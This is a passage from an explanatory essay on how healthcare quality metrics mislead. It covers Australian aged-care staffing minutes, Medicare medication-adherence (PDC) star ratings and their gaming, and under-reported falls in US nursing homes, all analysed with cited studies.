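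The finding also doesn't fit well with the simplest causal explanation. If well-run homes merely tended to have both more minutes and more contented residents, the study should have found an association between the two even if minutes had no effect on contentment. The targets themselves may have weakened that association. They began in October 2022, three months before the study period, and once homes hire to meet a government figure, minutes become a less reliable indicator of how good the manager is. That would be causal Goodhart of the kind in which the principal interferes with an intermediate step. Testing this would require comparing the association before and after October 2022.

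None of this makes it safe to run a home on very few staff. The royal commission found that staffing in many Australian homes fell well short of good or even acceptable practice, and said there was compelling evidence that overall staffing affects the quality of care. The government's analysis also cites a 2015 review by Dellefield and colleagues, which linked higher registered-nurse staffing to better care. The causal objection applies to such links too, because homes that employ more nurses may be better in other ways. But a resident who can't get out of bed without help needs somebody's time, whatever the correlations are. The American results on patients with little therapy also suggest that extra minutes help most when patients are getting few.

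The best explanation for the American therapy results therefore seems to be that pay steps had pushed facilities into diminishing returns, past the point where more therapy helped most patients. The Australian evidence doesn't yet separate the three explanations. Evaluators of the new funding would be best placed to do so, if they followed residents in the homes that were furthest behind and have since caught up. The government planned to begin an evaluation in early 2026. The government's stated objective is that homes should have enough staff to meet residents' needs, but it adds that this is "measured in practice by compliance" with the targets, so the policy can succeed by that test without anyone finding out whether residents are better off.

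## What does a high adherence score show?

Minutes of care are at least spent near the resident, whereas the usual adherence metric, the proportion of days covered (PDC), records prescriptions filled at a pharmacy. For a filled prescription to help, the patient has to take the medicine, the drug has to act on the body, and the effect has to prevent something that matters, such as a stroke. Every measure of adherence records one of these steps, and anyone who reads a high score as evidence of benefit is assuming that the later ones followed.

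American payers first measured whether patients were prescribed the right drugs. In *Absurdity and Gaming of Star Rating Measures Are Growing (Part 1)* (2022), an opinion piece in Pharmacy Times, the pharmacist Troy Trygstad recalls that in the 1990s, many health plans had fewer than half of their heart-attack patients on prescriptions for beta-blockers, which protect the heart. Once payers measured prescribing, the rate rose above 94%, and the measure was retired in 2007. Yet repeat heart attacks and similar events did not fall as much as expected from the evidence for the drugs. Studies of pharmacy claims suggested that this was partly because patients never filled about a third of prescriptions and never refilled about a third of the rest. Payers therefore began measuring refills.

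| Measure | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PDC | The pharmacy dispensed enough tablets for the period | Whether the person took any |
| Pill count | How many tablets have left the bottle | Where they went |
| Electronic cap | When somebody opened the bottle | What came out and who took it |
| Ticked care-plan task | The worker's statement that they gave or prompted the medicine | Whether the worker saw the person swallow it |
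| Blood pressure reading | The result on one day | Whether the medicine caused it |

A tick can be better evidence than a pharmacy record or much worse. If the care worker who visits the woman with heart failure watches her swallow her tablets, no refill date can match that. If the worker ticks every box in the car afterwards, the ticks show little more than that there was a visit. (The woman can defeat most of these measures herself by throwing doses away.)

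### The 80% rule

CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Technical Notes* (2025) set out how Medicare calculates PDC. Medicare counts covered days over a treatment period that runs from the person's first fill of the year to the end of the year, or until they die or leave the plan, if that is sooner. Each fill covers the number of days' supply in the pharmacy's record, and tablets left over from an early refill of the same drug carry forward. Medicare has three adherence measures, for statins, for diabetes medicines other than insulin, and for the main family of blood pressure drugs (RAS antagonists, such as lisinopril). The measures include only members with at least two fills and a treatment period of at least 91 days.

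A plan's score depends only on the share of its members who reach 80%, so a member at 79% lowers it as much as one at 10%, and a plan that wants stars will concentrate on people close to 80%. A second set of thresholds converts that share into stars. On the blood pressure measure in the 2026 ratings, a plan in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, got one star if fewer than 84% of its members passed and five if at least 93% did.

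CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* gives each adherence measure a weight of 3. Together, these measures account for 9 of the 28 points of weight on the drug side of the ratings for a plan scored on every measure. CMS measures actual blood pressure control separately on the medical side, also with a weight of 3. The 2027 ratings use refills from 2025, according to the Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA, 2026), which developed the adherence measures. Each adherence measure's weight drops to 1 for the 2028 ratings because CMS will start adjusting the scores for members' age, sex, income and disability, and it treats a measure changed that much as new. The weight returns to 3 for 2029, as RISE's *Star Ratings measure set shrinks cut point strategy* confirms.

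These weights matter because a plan with four stars earns bonus payments, and half a star on a large contract can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses*. Clover Insurance Company sued over its 2026 rating and called the adherence measures "disconnected" from its quality in its *Plaintiffs Response to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In May 2026 a federal judge threw out 20 measures as applied to Clover, including all three on adherence, but on other grounds. The judge found that CMS had used data sources the statute doesn't allow and had not put measures through the required public comment, according to the law firm Crowell's analysis, *Clover Insurance v. HHS*. CMS has appealed. Clover says its larger plans get five stars for 2027 without the 20 measures and would have got 4.5 with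 them.

### Where the high scores come from

Scores have risen a long way since the measures entered the ratings in 2012. To earn five stars on the blood pressure measure, a Medicare Advantage plan needed 83% of members to pass in 2017 and 88% in 2019, according to *Measuring Adherence* (Farley, Kumar and Urick, 2019). In the 2026 ratings it needed 93%. Farley and colleagues doubt that people take their medicines this reliably. They cite a study of Medicare patients aged 66 to 75 in which only 42% had a PDC of 80% or more for statins two years after a heart attack.

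Part of this gap comes from who is counted. The measure leaves out people who stop after one fill, because it requires two, and people who stopped for good the year before, because it restarts each year. Someone who quits a statin in December counts as adherent that year and then drops out of the measure. A plan could score 93% every year even if a large share of the people who started the drug had stopped taking it.

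Another part could come from larger supplies per refill. Trygstad had heard that one plan, which he doesn't name, was moving its members to 100-day supplies. Somebody who collects 100 days' supply on 1 January, 11 April and 20 July is covered for 300 of 365 days, or 82%, and passes even if they take none of the tablets. Somebody who collects three 90-day supplies is covered for only 270 days, or 74%, and fails.

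Long fills can also change the score of somebody who does take the medicine. Suppose a man takes his tablet three days out of four and refills when the bottle is empty. With 30-day bottles, each lasts him 40 days and his PDC for the year is 75%. With 100-day bottles, each lasts about 133 days, so he collects them on days 1, 134 and 267. The first two cover 100 days each and the third covers the remaining 99, for a total of 299 days, or 82%. He passes because the third bottle's days count as covered once the pharmacy dispenses it, before he has missed any of its doses. With 90-day bottles he would be back at 75%, so the effect depends on where the year ends in his refill cycle.

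Farley and colleagues describe automatic refills, like the monthly postal supplies in the earlier example, as an early strategy plans could use to raise PDC. CMS limited the practice in 2013 to reduce waste from medicines people didn't need. Pharmacists also call people who are about to fail the measure for the year. In Pharmacy Times' *Refill Metrics vs Real Outcomes* (2026), the pharmacist Sarah Billups describes December calls to get a patient to refill "by Tuesday, or she flunks the measure". She has made such calls and found the work extremely unsatisfying.

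The same practices can also help patients. If a woman misses doses only because she can't drive to a pharmacy ten miles away, posting her tablets solves the problem. Posting tablets doesn't help a man who stopped taking them because they made him dizzy, but it raises his score just as much. Whether a plan is gaming the measure depends partly on whether it knows why he stopped and sends the tablets anyway. None of these sources shows how much of the rise in scores came from each kind of patient.

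Passing on one medicine is also weak evidence of adherence to the others. Farley and colleagues built a broader measure from 71 kinds of medicine and tested it on adults under 65 in North Carolina's Medicaid programme. People taking at least four of these kinds passed if they had a PDC of at least 80% for three-quarters or more of them. In 2017, 49% of the people who passed the blood pressure measure failed the broad one. A health plan has little reason to telephone these people about their other medicines, because it earns stars for adherence to only three kinds.

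### Noise in the dates

Even when no one is trying to raise it, PDC depends on which date is used for each prescription. Healthcare Economist's *Why your measurement of medication adherence may be flawed* summarises work by Zheng and colleagues (2026), who compared the dates when prescriptions were written, billed and picked up, using data on heart and blood pressure medicines from 2009 to 2019. Median PDC ranged from 0.747 to 0.794 depending on the date, and more than 15% of patients crossed the 80% line when the researchers used written dates instead of billing dates. Medicare uses pharmacy claims, so the 15% overstates its problem. The error that matters for Medicare is the delay between billing and pickup, which can be long when refills are automatic.

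Zheng and colleagues prefer a version of PDC that counts only part of any very long gap, since such a gap may mean that the patient and doctor decided to stop the medication. This is fairer to patients who did. But median scores on this version run from 0.959 to 0.977, which makes it hard to distinguish patients by their scores.

Hospital stays cause a different error. The hospital supplies the medicine, so the tablets at home last longer and the next refill comes late. CMS has corrected for this until now, but PQA (2023) reports that it will drop the correction from the 2026 measurement year, partly because the correction complicates the new adjustment for age, income and disability. Suppose an older woman breaks her hip and spends 80 days in hospital and a nursing facility. At home she takes every tablet and refills on time, so she needs only 285 days' supply for the year. Her PDC is 78%,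 and she counts as non-adherent without having missed a dose. This error will mostly affect plans whose members are often in hospital.

Chance also affects small plans' star ratings, because the thresholds are so close together. If a plan has 300 members on blood pressure drugs and a true pass rate of 91%, luck alone will put its score between about 88% and 94% in most years. Scores in that range earn three, four or five stars under the 2026 thresholds, so a five-star plan can lose its fifth star the next year through the regressional effect alone.

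### Blood pressure in those who passed and those who missed

If a high PDC shows that people take their medicine, people who meet the adherence measure for blood pressure medicine should have better blood pressure. *Blood Pressure Control Among Adherent vs Nonadherent Medicare Patients With Hypertension* (2026) tested this in 5,206 patients of one Colorado health system who were eligible for the measure in 2023. It compared the year's last primary care blood pressure readings of the 77.9% who met the measure with those of the rest.

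Among patients who met the adherence threshold, 77.2% had a blood pressure reading below 140/90, compared with 73.5% of those who missed it (odds ratio 1.22, interval 1.05 to 1.42). With the stricter limit of 130/80, the figures were 45.9% and 43.4%, a difference that chance could explain. A Taiwanese study the paper cites found a similar gap at the looser limit, 60.0% compared with 55.8%.

The one-star and five-star thresholds are nine percentage points of members apart. If a plan moves nine in every hundred members from failing the adherence measure to passing it, and the medicine accounts for the whole 3.7-point gap, then about one more member in 300 has controlled blood pressure.

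The small gap doesn't show that the drugs fail to work. Some people who miss the measure take other blood pressure drugs that it doesn't count, and others miss it because their doctor changed the treatment. The researchers read the records of 20 randomly chosen patients who had missed it, with PDCs between 0.1 and 0.7, and found that ten had changed dose or come off the drug for a time. If a patient is told to halve her tablets, a 30-day bottle lasts her 60 days and her PDC drops to 0.5, even though she is following instructions. People may also take their tablets more carefully just before an appointment, as the paper notes, and a single blood pressure reading is noisy.

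In the same paper, patients with supplies of more than 30 days were more likely to meet the measure (odds ratio 1.54, interval 1.04 to 2.27) but not more likely to have controlled blood pressure (0.90, interval 0.58 to 1.38), though the second interval is too wide to rule out a real benefit or harm. Patients who used mail-order pharmacy were more likely both to meet the measure (2.10) and to have controlled blood pressure (1.24). Mail order may help people take their medicine, or organised people may prefer it. White patients were less likely than others to meet the measure but more likely to have controlled blood pressure. A payer could therefore rank clinics differently by adherence than by blood pressure, depending on whom each clinic serves.

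In the interview, Billups gives figures for diabetes that show the opposite pattern. Among 979 patients, 70% of those who passed the adherence measure had controlled blood sugar, compared with 76% of those who failed. It seems unlikely that the medicine made anyone worse. People with mild diabetes have good readings to begin with and less reason to collect their medicine promptly.

### People who take placebo reliably

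Those comparisons looked at readings on one day. Over longer periods, people who take their medicine reliably do much better than people who don't, even when the medicine is a placebo. This weakens the best argument for paying plans to raise adherence, which relies on that difference in outcomes.

The classic evidence comes from a trial in men who had survived a heart attack. In *Influence of Adherence to Treatment and Response of Cholesterol on Mortality in the Coronary Drug Project*, the Coronary Drug Project Research Group (1980) compared men who took at least 80% of their capsules with men who took less. Among those given clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% died within five years, against 24.6% of the others. In the placebo group, the figures were 15.1% and 28.3%. The drug itself made almost no difference, since 20.0% of all the men on clofibrate died,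 against 20.9% of those on placebo.

Simpson, Eurich and colleagues (2006) pooled 21 studies with 46,847 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of the Association Between Adherence to Drug Therapy and Mortality* and found the same pattern across trials and cohorts. The odds ratio for death was 0.55 for good adherence to a beneficial drug and 0.56 for good adherence to placebo. Good adherence to drugs that turned out to be harmful was associated with a higher risk of death (odds ratio 2.90, though the interval runs from 1.04 to 8.11).

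Researchers call this the healthy-adherer effect. People who take capsules as instructed may also exercise, eat better and turn up for appointments. Illness can also reduce adherence, because people who are getting sicker often stop taking their tablets. *Adherence Adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) reanalysed the trial's placebo group with statistical methods that allow for changes in the men's health during the trial. The gap in deaths shrank to about 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Researchers can therefore remove much of the effect if they have detailed clinical records, which a payer with only pharmacy claims lacks.

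PDC may still be useful for selecting which members to call. A member who stops refilling may be getting ill or confused, and a phone call could reveal that whether or not the tablets work. PDC is a much weaker guide to intervention, because getting a careless person to refill on time doesn't make him careful. A payer that expects better refills to eliminate the full difference in deaths between members with high and low scores is likely to run into a causal Goodhart effect.

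### Trials that tried to raise adherence

A trial can avoid the healthy-adherer effect by randomly assigning people to receive help with their medicines. *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes After Myocardial Infarction* (Volpp, Troxel and colleagues, 2017) reports the HeartStrong trial, in which 1,509 people who had recently had a heart attack received either usual care or a package of help. The package included electronic pill bottles, a lottery that paid out only to people who had taken their medicine, and a friend or relative the programme could alert. After a year, the groups did not differ significantly in deaths and readmissions for heart or vascular disease (hazard ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.71 to 1.52).

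HeartStrong is weak evidence against the value of adherence itself, because the package hardly changed adherence. Average PDC was 0.46 with the package and 0.42 without it. It shows that reminders and prizes may not get people to take their medicine, which should worry anyone who plans to improve on them with a learning system that sends prompts.

Removing the cost to patients had slightly more effect. Choudhry, Avorn and colleagues (2011), in *Full Coverage for Preventive Medications after Myocardial Infarction*, randomised the insurance of 5,855 patients so that some paid nothing for their heart medicines. Adherence rose by 4 to 6 percentage points from a base of between 36% and 49%. The main outcome, which combined major vascular events with procedures to reopen arteries, did not clearly improve (hazard ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.04). First major vascular events alone fell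 (0.86, confidence interval 0.74 to 0.99), but this was a secondary result and only just statistically significant.

Outcomes have improved when someone did more than remind patients to take their medicines. In *Pharmacist Intervention to Improve Medication Adherence in Heart Failure*, Murray, Young and colleagues (2007) gave some of 314 low-income patients a pharmacist who taught them about their medicines, watched for problems and kept in touch with their doctors. Adherence, measured with electronic bottle caps, was 79% in this group and 68% in the other. The pharmacist group also had about 19% fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions. Most of the gain in adherence faded after the nine-month programme ended. The pharmacist may also have helped in ways unrelated to adherence, such as noticing swollen ankles.

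Castellano, Pocock and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler regimen in *Polypill Strategy in Secondary Cardiovascular Prevention*, giving older heart-attack survivors either one capsule containing three medicines or usual care. More people in the capsule group reported high adherence (74% against 63% after two years), and fewer had a major cardiovascular event or died of one (9.5% against 12.7%). But blood pressure and cholesterol were about the same in both groups, so it isn't obvious how the capsule helped.

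Successes like these are uncommon. *Interventions for Enhancing Medication Adherence* (Nieuwlaat, Wilczynski and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 182 randomised trials. Of the 17 with the lowest risk of bias, five improved both adherence and a clinical outcome, and the reviewers could find nothing the five had in common. Taking an effective medicine is surely better than not taking it, but these trials are no evidence that a plan gets the same benefit by using bigger bottles to move members from 79% to 81%.

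### Near-perfect adherence in frail people

All of this assumes that the prescription is right. For a frail person on many medicines it may not be, and a perfect score then means that she is getting every dose of a prescription that is wrong for her. Low adherence could itself lead to such an error. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes only half her blood pressure tablets may raise the dose until her readings come down. If a home-care agency then starts giving her every tablet on time, she gets twice the amount that was working.

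Observational evidence suggests that such people may be overtreated. In *Treatment With Multiple Blood Pressure Medications, Achieved Blood Pressure, and Mortality in Older Nursing Home Residents*, Benetos, Labat and colleagues (2015) followed 1,127 French and Italian residents aged 80 and over. Those who took two or more blood pressure drugs and had a systolic pressure (the higher number) below 130 were more likely to die than the others (hazard ratio 1.78, interval 1.34 to 2.37). But low blood pressure can be a sign of approaching death, so these residents may already have been sicker, which is the healthy-adherer problem in reverse.

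A decade later Benetos and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in a randomised trial, *Reduction of Antihypertensive Treatment in Nursing Home Residents*. Its 1,048 participants were aged 80 or over, took more than one blood pressure drug and had a systolic pressure below 130. Doctors gradually withdrew drugs from half of them. About 62% of that group died during follow-up, compared with 60% under usual care (hazard ratio 1.02, interval 0.86 to 1.21). The trial found no clear effect on deaths, though the earlier study had suggested that withdrawing drugs might save lives.

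So for people like these, extra medicine seems to stop lengthening life beyond some point, though there is no good evidence that it shortens it. This is still an extremal failure, because the metric counts every covered day as worth having. The findings don't justify stopping anyone's tablets without a doctor, since trials of this kind select their patients and monitor them closely.

The Medicare measure can count a doctor's careful withdrawal of a drug as failure. Suppose a doctor stops a frail man's lisinopril at the end of June, after two 90-day fills. His treatment period still runs to 31 December, so his PDC is 49%, below the 80% needed to pass. He would have passed if he had died in June, because the treatment period ends at death. In a plan with 1,000 members on these drugs and a pass rate of 93%, twenty such decisions would lower the rate to 91%, and the plan would lose its fifth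 star. If the doctor waited until late October to stop the drug, the man would reach 80% and the plan's rate would not fall.

CMS exempts some people from the blood pressure measure, including those in hospice or on dialysis, but it doesn't exempt people for frailty. Other measures in the same ratings, such as the one on eye examinations for people with diabetes, exclude older people with both frailty and advanced illness. In its case against CMS, Clover argued that an adherence measure's design can reward dispensing that isn't clinically appropriate, according to RISE's *Court tells CMS to redo Clover's star rating*. The treatment of withdrawn drugs gives that argument some support, whatever happens on appeal.

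The 2027 ratings do include a new measure that discourages some medication use. It counts older members who take several anticholinergic drugs at once, which can cause confusion, and it has a weight of 1, compared with 9 for adherence. CMS has also asked for ideas on how to measure unnecessary care. Plans telephone patients in December about their refills, but a few respondents pointed out, PQA reports, that plans often can't see enough of a patient's condition to know whether a treatment is appropriate.

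## When does a low fall count mean fewer falls?

A fall count measures the goal of care more directly than a refill record does, since good care should prevent harms like broken hips. But serious falls are so rare in any one home that chance can change the count a lot, and the staff who keep the record can leave falls out of it. A home with no recorded falls therefore may or may not be safer than its neighbour.

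### Luck in a home of 60

American nursing homes' own records show that an average of 3.4% of long-stay residents (those in the home for more than 100 days) had a fall with a major injury in the year to June 2023. The figure appears in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a study by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG).

In a home with 60 such residents, each with exactly that risk, an average of two will have a serious fall in a year. The chance that none will is 0.966 to the power 60, or about 13%, and the chance that four or more will is about 15%. A home with four publishes a rate of 6.7%, nearly twice the national average, and a home with none publishes a rate of zero, though the care in the two may be identical.

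Inspectors who respond to bad years will therefore usually see an improvement. If they visit every home of this kind that had four or more serious falls, about 85% of those homes will have three or fewer the next year, even if the visits achieve nothing. A year without a serious fall is less likely to be due to chance in a large home. With 200 residents at the same risk, the probability is only about one in a thousand, so an inspector might first ask whether the home is recording all its falls.

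RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), a technical report for CMS, directly tests how much luck affects the published rates. The researchers randomly split each home's residents into two halves, calculated a fall rate for each half and compared the two. The current measure had a reliability of 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation between homes is noise. By the formula for the regressional effect, a home with a recorded rate of zero has an expected rate of about 2.4%, compared with an average of 3.67% that year.

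Even 0.34 overstates how well fall counts reflect safety. When a home habitually leaves falls out of its records, both halves of its residents have low rates, so its poor recording shows up in the test as a real difference between homes.

The assessments used to calculate the measure also contain errors. *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, a systematic review, describes a study that compared older versions of the assessment form with residents' medical charts. The form and chart agreed on whether a resident had fallen in 65% of cases for the past 30 days and 75% for the past 180 days. Some of this agreement is due to chance. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.29 for 30 days and 0.5 for 180 days.

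### Whose residents fall

Homes also differ in who lives there. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls Resulting in Hospitalization Among Medicare-Enrolled Nursing Home Residents* (2025), a companion to the first study, used hospital claims to count falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury. It found 42,864 in a year, and 1,911 of the residents died in hospital. Women and older residents had higher rates than men and younger residents. The rate was 27 falls per 100,000 resident days during short stays and 7 during long stays.

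Medicare's public website shows the opposite, with long-stay residents falling four times as often, because it counts falls per stay rather than per day. The median short stay lasts 18 days and the median long stay 338. At the rates above, the risk is about 0.5% over 18 days and about 2.4% over 338 days. A daughter choosing a home for her mother's three weeks of rehabilitation could easily conclude that short stays are safer, even though each day of a short stay is nearly four times as risky as a day of a long stay.

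The measure does not adjust for how frail a home's residents are. According to RTI International's *Standing Technical Expert Panel (TEP) for the Falls with Major Injury* (2025), the record of a meeting of outside experts, CMS prefers this because it regards serious falls as "never events", harms that should not happen to any patient. The choice has some merit, since adjusting for frailty can make poor care of frail people look like an expected result. But without an adjustment, a home can lower its rate by admitting people who are less likely to fall.

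RTI International also checked whether a new version of the measure, which adds hospital and emergency claims, correlates with other signs of quality. The researchers expected homes with more serious falls to have more hospital admissions, more emergency visits and less nursing time. Only emergency visits matched that expectation, with a correlation of 0.15, and this may be partly because the new version uses emergency visits to find falls. The correlation with hospital admissions was −0.08. Serious falls were slightly more common in homes with more nursing time (0.15), perhaps because staff there help more people to walk or send more of them for X-rays.

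By contrast, HHS OIG found that homes with more registered-nurse time had fewer falls that ended in hospital, after adjusting for residents' average age, the mix of short and long stays, home size and several other characteristics. The two analyses count different falls and different staff, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a ranking of homes by raw fall rate could change considerably after adjustment.

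### Falls missing from the record

To study how nursing homes report falls, HHS OIG started with hospital claims, which the homes don't write. It searched for people on Medicare who were admitted to hospital between July 2022 and June 2023 with codes for both a fall and a major injury, such as a fracture or bleeding around the brain. It then matched each person to a nursing home that had discharged them within a day of the admission. Homes must complete an assessment when a resident leaves for hospital and record any fall on it, so the investigators could check whether the home had recorded the fall.

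They found 42,236 falls. For 18,369 of them (43%), the home's assessment did not record a fall with major injury. Homes with the lowest published rates (0–2%) left out almost two-thirds of their falls, while those with the highest (5% or more) left out about one-third. One large non-profit home in New York recorded only 3 of its 13 falls and had a published rate of 1.3% and a five-star rating.

HHS OIG concludes that low published rates are likely to come from failure to report falls, not from safer care. The link between low rates and unreported falls is partly arithmetic, because every fall a home leaves out lowers its published rate. Suppose many homes each have 100 long-stay residents and six serious falls a year, and every fall has the same 43% chance of going unrecorded. By chance, some homes will record only one or two falls and publish a rate of 1% or 2%. On average, homes with a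 rate of 2% or less will have left out 71% of their falls, compared with 14% for homes with a rate of 5% or more. This gap is larger than the one HHS OIG found, even though no home in the example is deliberately hiding falls.

This arithmetic has a weaker effect in the real data because homes also differ in how many falls they have. The published rate also covers only long-stay residents, while the investigators checked both long and short stays. Still, random omission would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence of gaming, though it gives families good reason not to take a low rate at face value.

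### Carelessness or gaming?

HHS OIG did not determine why homes left falls out. Its breakdown by type of home and resident gives some clues.

| Comparison | Share of falls left out | Does it suggest gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Long stays and short stays | 27% and 54% | No, since only the long-stay measure counts towards the star rating |
| For-profit and government homes | 45% and 33% | Somewhat, though they may differ in staffing and residents |
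| Five-star and one-star homes | 45% and 43% | Hardly |
| Rural and other homes | 31% and 48% | Unclear |
| South Dakota and Washington, DC | 21% and 64% | Not obviously, since the same federal ratings apply in both |

A home that wanted to protect its star rating would have most reason to hide long-stay residents' falls, but homes record those falls better than short-stay residents' falls. One innocent explanation is that staff know long-stay residents well but pay little attention to the discharge form of someone who stayed two weeks and has already left for hospital.

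An earlier HHS OIG study of home care, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), also suggests that agencies omit falls even when they have little incentive to. It used the same approach for 39,900 serious falls between July 2020 and June 2021 and found that agencies had not reported 55% of them. The falls measure did not affect the agencies' star ratings or pay, and Medicare did not publish it until April 2022. Yet the pattern was much the same as in nursing homes. The third of agencies with the lowest published fall rates had left out 78% of falls, compared with 43% for the third with the highest rates. Agencies had also left out 65% of Black patients' falls and 54% of White patients' falls, a difference that a wish for better scores doesn't easily explain.

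For another 5,757 falls, the agency had submitted no matching assessment. The assessment was missing for 8% of falls in traditional Medicare and 29% in Medicare Advantage. Traditional Medicare doesn't pay an agency until the agency submits certain other assessments, and HHS OIG thinks this may make agencies more diligent about the rest. Financial incentives may therefore improve or corrupt records, depending on whether the payer rewards complete forms or low fall counts.

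RTI International's report on the expert panel gives three possible reasons for under-reporting. Staff may misread the form's examples of a major injury as a complete list, not hear about a fracture that the hospital finds later, or want to avoid a bad score. If the under-reporting is unintentional, as in the first two explanations, the provider recorded the fall but not the severity of the injury, and adding the hospital's diagnosis to that record should recover most of the missing cases.

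RTI International reports that in nursing homes, counting falls with injuries that the home had not recorded as major raises the average rate from 3.67% to 4.17%. Adding falls that appear only in hospital and emergency claims raises it to 9.36%, so these falls account for more than 90% of the total increase. In home care, the same two steps raise the average from 1.02% to 1.29% and then to 1.61%, so nearly half of the increase comes from injuries that the agency had not recorded as major. This is understandable, since an agency's nurse visits a few times a week and may not hear what the X-ray showed. A nursing home has less excuse, because it is supposed to update its form when it learns how bad the injury was.

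The remaining explanations are carelessness and gaming, which the nursing-home figures can't fully separate. In its reply to the 2025 study, CMS wrote that some homes may document in ways that keep residents from counting against them, "as an attempt to avoid reporting". As a rule of thumb, its inspectors should refer a home for investigation if they find inaccurate assessments for three or more residents and signs that the staff who completed them knew they were inaccurate. Carelessness probably still explains much of the 43%, because homes also do badly at recording falls that don't affect their star ratings.

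The incentive to omit falls has recently grown. The long-stay falls measure, based on 2025 records, affects Medicare payments to nursing homes in the payment year that began in October 2026. Medicare withholds 2% of payments and redistributes between 50% and 70% of that money according to performance (CMS fact sheet, 2026). If omissions for long-stay residents now rise above 27% while those for short-stay residents hold steady, gaming will be the most likely explanation. CMS has also begun to audit homes' medical records, which should discourage omissions.

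### Hospital claims as a second record

The obvious remedy is for Medicare to check hospital claims for falls routinely, as its investigators did once. The experts who advised on this in 2025 split evenly between two options. The cautious option uses claims only to establish how badly someone was hurt in a fall the home recorded. The broader option also counts falls that appear only in claims.

Supporters of the broader option pointed out that it would find the most missed falls. Critics objected that hospitals aren't required or paid to code the cause of an injury, so some hospitals and states do it more than others. A home could then score well because a nearby hospital often omits these codes. The measure may also miss a fall when a doctor treats a broken wrist at the home, because that generates no hospital claim. Treatment on site could spare a frail resident a night in the emergency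 department, or it could deny her care she needed.

RTI International's November 2025 specification for long-stay residents adopts the broader option. The share of homes with no serious falls drops from 11.6% to 1.5%, and reliability rises from 0.34 to 0.46, partly because there are more events to count. In the home of 60 residents, a true risk of 9.36% would reduce the chance of a year with no serious falls from 13% to about 0.3%.

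The new version has a longer list of major injuries, including head injuries without loss of consciousness and scratched corneas, and it also includes emergency visits that did not lead to a hospital stay. A home could reasonably have called some of these added injuries minor under the old definition, so the higher average doesn't mean that homes had been hiding about six in ten serious falls.

The change has reached home care but not yet the nursing-home measure that matters most, the one for long-stay residents. The home-care measure has included hospital and emergency claims since 1 January 2026, according to the trade publication Home Health Line. For the long-stay measure, CMS says on its *Quality Measures* page that it will give dates for public reporting later. LeadingAge Minnesota, an association of care providers, says star ratings still use the version that homes report themselves.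 The programme through which Medicare has begun to adjust homes' pay appears to use that version too. *CMS Issues FY27 SNF Final Payment Rule*, a summary of the 2026 payment rule by the nursing-home trade association AHCA/NCAL, describes the long-stay falls measure as using homes' assessments. HHS OIG lists both of its 2025 recommendations as still open and expects an update in January 2027.

### More falls on paper

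Hospital claims raised the average recorded fall rate, but the number of actual falls did not change. Any improvement in detection has this effect, because recorded falls equal actual falls multiplied by the share that somebody notices and writes down.

In a hypothetical care home, residents fall ten times a month and staff record six of the falls. The others happen at night or behind a closed door, or the resident gets up again and tells nobody. The home installs cameras and floor sensors that catch nine falls in ten, and its count rises from six to nine. Staff then use the footage to find out what people trip over, and falls drop to eight a month. The count is now about seven, which is 20% higher than at the start, even though residents are falling 20% less often.

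A manager whose bonus depends on the count would have been better off without the cameras. A payer who compares this home with a neighbouring home that relies on staff reports will prefer the neighbour, even if its residents fall more. Comparing fall counts between homes, or over time in one home, is fair only if the falls were detected in the same way.

Cameras should change the count of minor falls much more than the count of major injuries, since somebody with a broken hip usually can't get up and hide the fall. A home that starts to monitor its corridors may therefore record more falls while the share that cause serious injury goes down. The missing major injuries in the Inspector General's studies are mostly a different problem, because a hospital had treated every one of these people but their injuries weren't accurately entered on a form.

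Some falls missing from a home's assessments may be described in its clinic notes. In *Accuracy of Minimum Data Set Fall Assessments in Long-Term Care Residents* (2024), Graham, Li and colleagues built a program that searches clinic notes for descriptions of falls, and used it on records from 114 long-term care facilities for US veterans. When they checked its results against the charts of 200 patients, 99% of the falls it had flagged were real. A program like this can find falls left off the assessment, but only if someone described them in the notes, so a home with sparse notes would still look safe.

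### The resident who never stands up

Even a complete and accurate count can mislead, because people who spend less time on their feet have fewer chances to fall. The 84-year-old woman with heart failure and a bad hip might spend two hours a day on her feet and fall once in every 500 hours of standing and walking, or about one and a half times a year. If her care worker starts bringing breakfast to her bed and everyone urges her to stay in her chair, she might be on her feet for only 12 minutes a day. Even if her legs then weaken and her risk of falling per hour on her feet doubles, she will fall only about 0.3 times a year, 80% less than before.

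If a payer selects homes with no falls and gets many whose residents hardly walk, the failure is extremal. It is adversarial if a manager keeps residents seated to get a good score. A worker who brings a resident breakfast in bed for fear of an accident isn't trying to improve the score, but the effect on the resident's legs is the same.

American hospitals have had a financial reason to avoid patient falls since 2008, when CMS classed them as never events and stopped paying for the inpatient costs they caused, according to *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a review of research on alarms that sound when a patient gets up. Under a separate programme, the quarter of hospitals that do worst on a set of hospital-acquired harms also lose 1% of their Medicare payments. *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis* notes that the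 programme's fall component covers hip fractures but leaves out most other major injuries, such as skull fractures.

Sharon Inouye, a physician at Harvard Medical School, objected to the policy early on. *Clarifying "never events" and introducing "always events"* summarises her editorial, which argued that no evidence showed hospitals could consistently prevent falls, and that falls can happen "even when hospitals provide the best possible care". She expected the policy to reduce patients' mobility and increase the use of physical restraints. In a 2017 article with Growdon and Shorr, she returned to the conflict between preventing falls and keeping patients moving.

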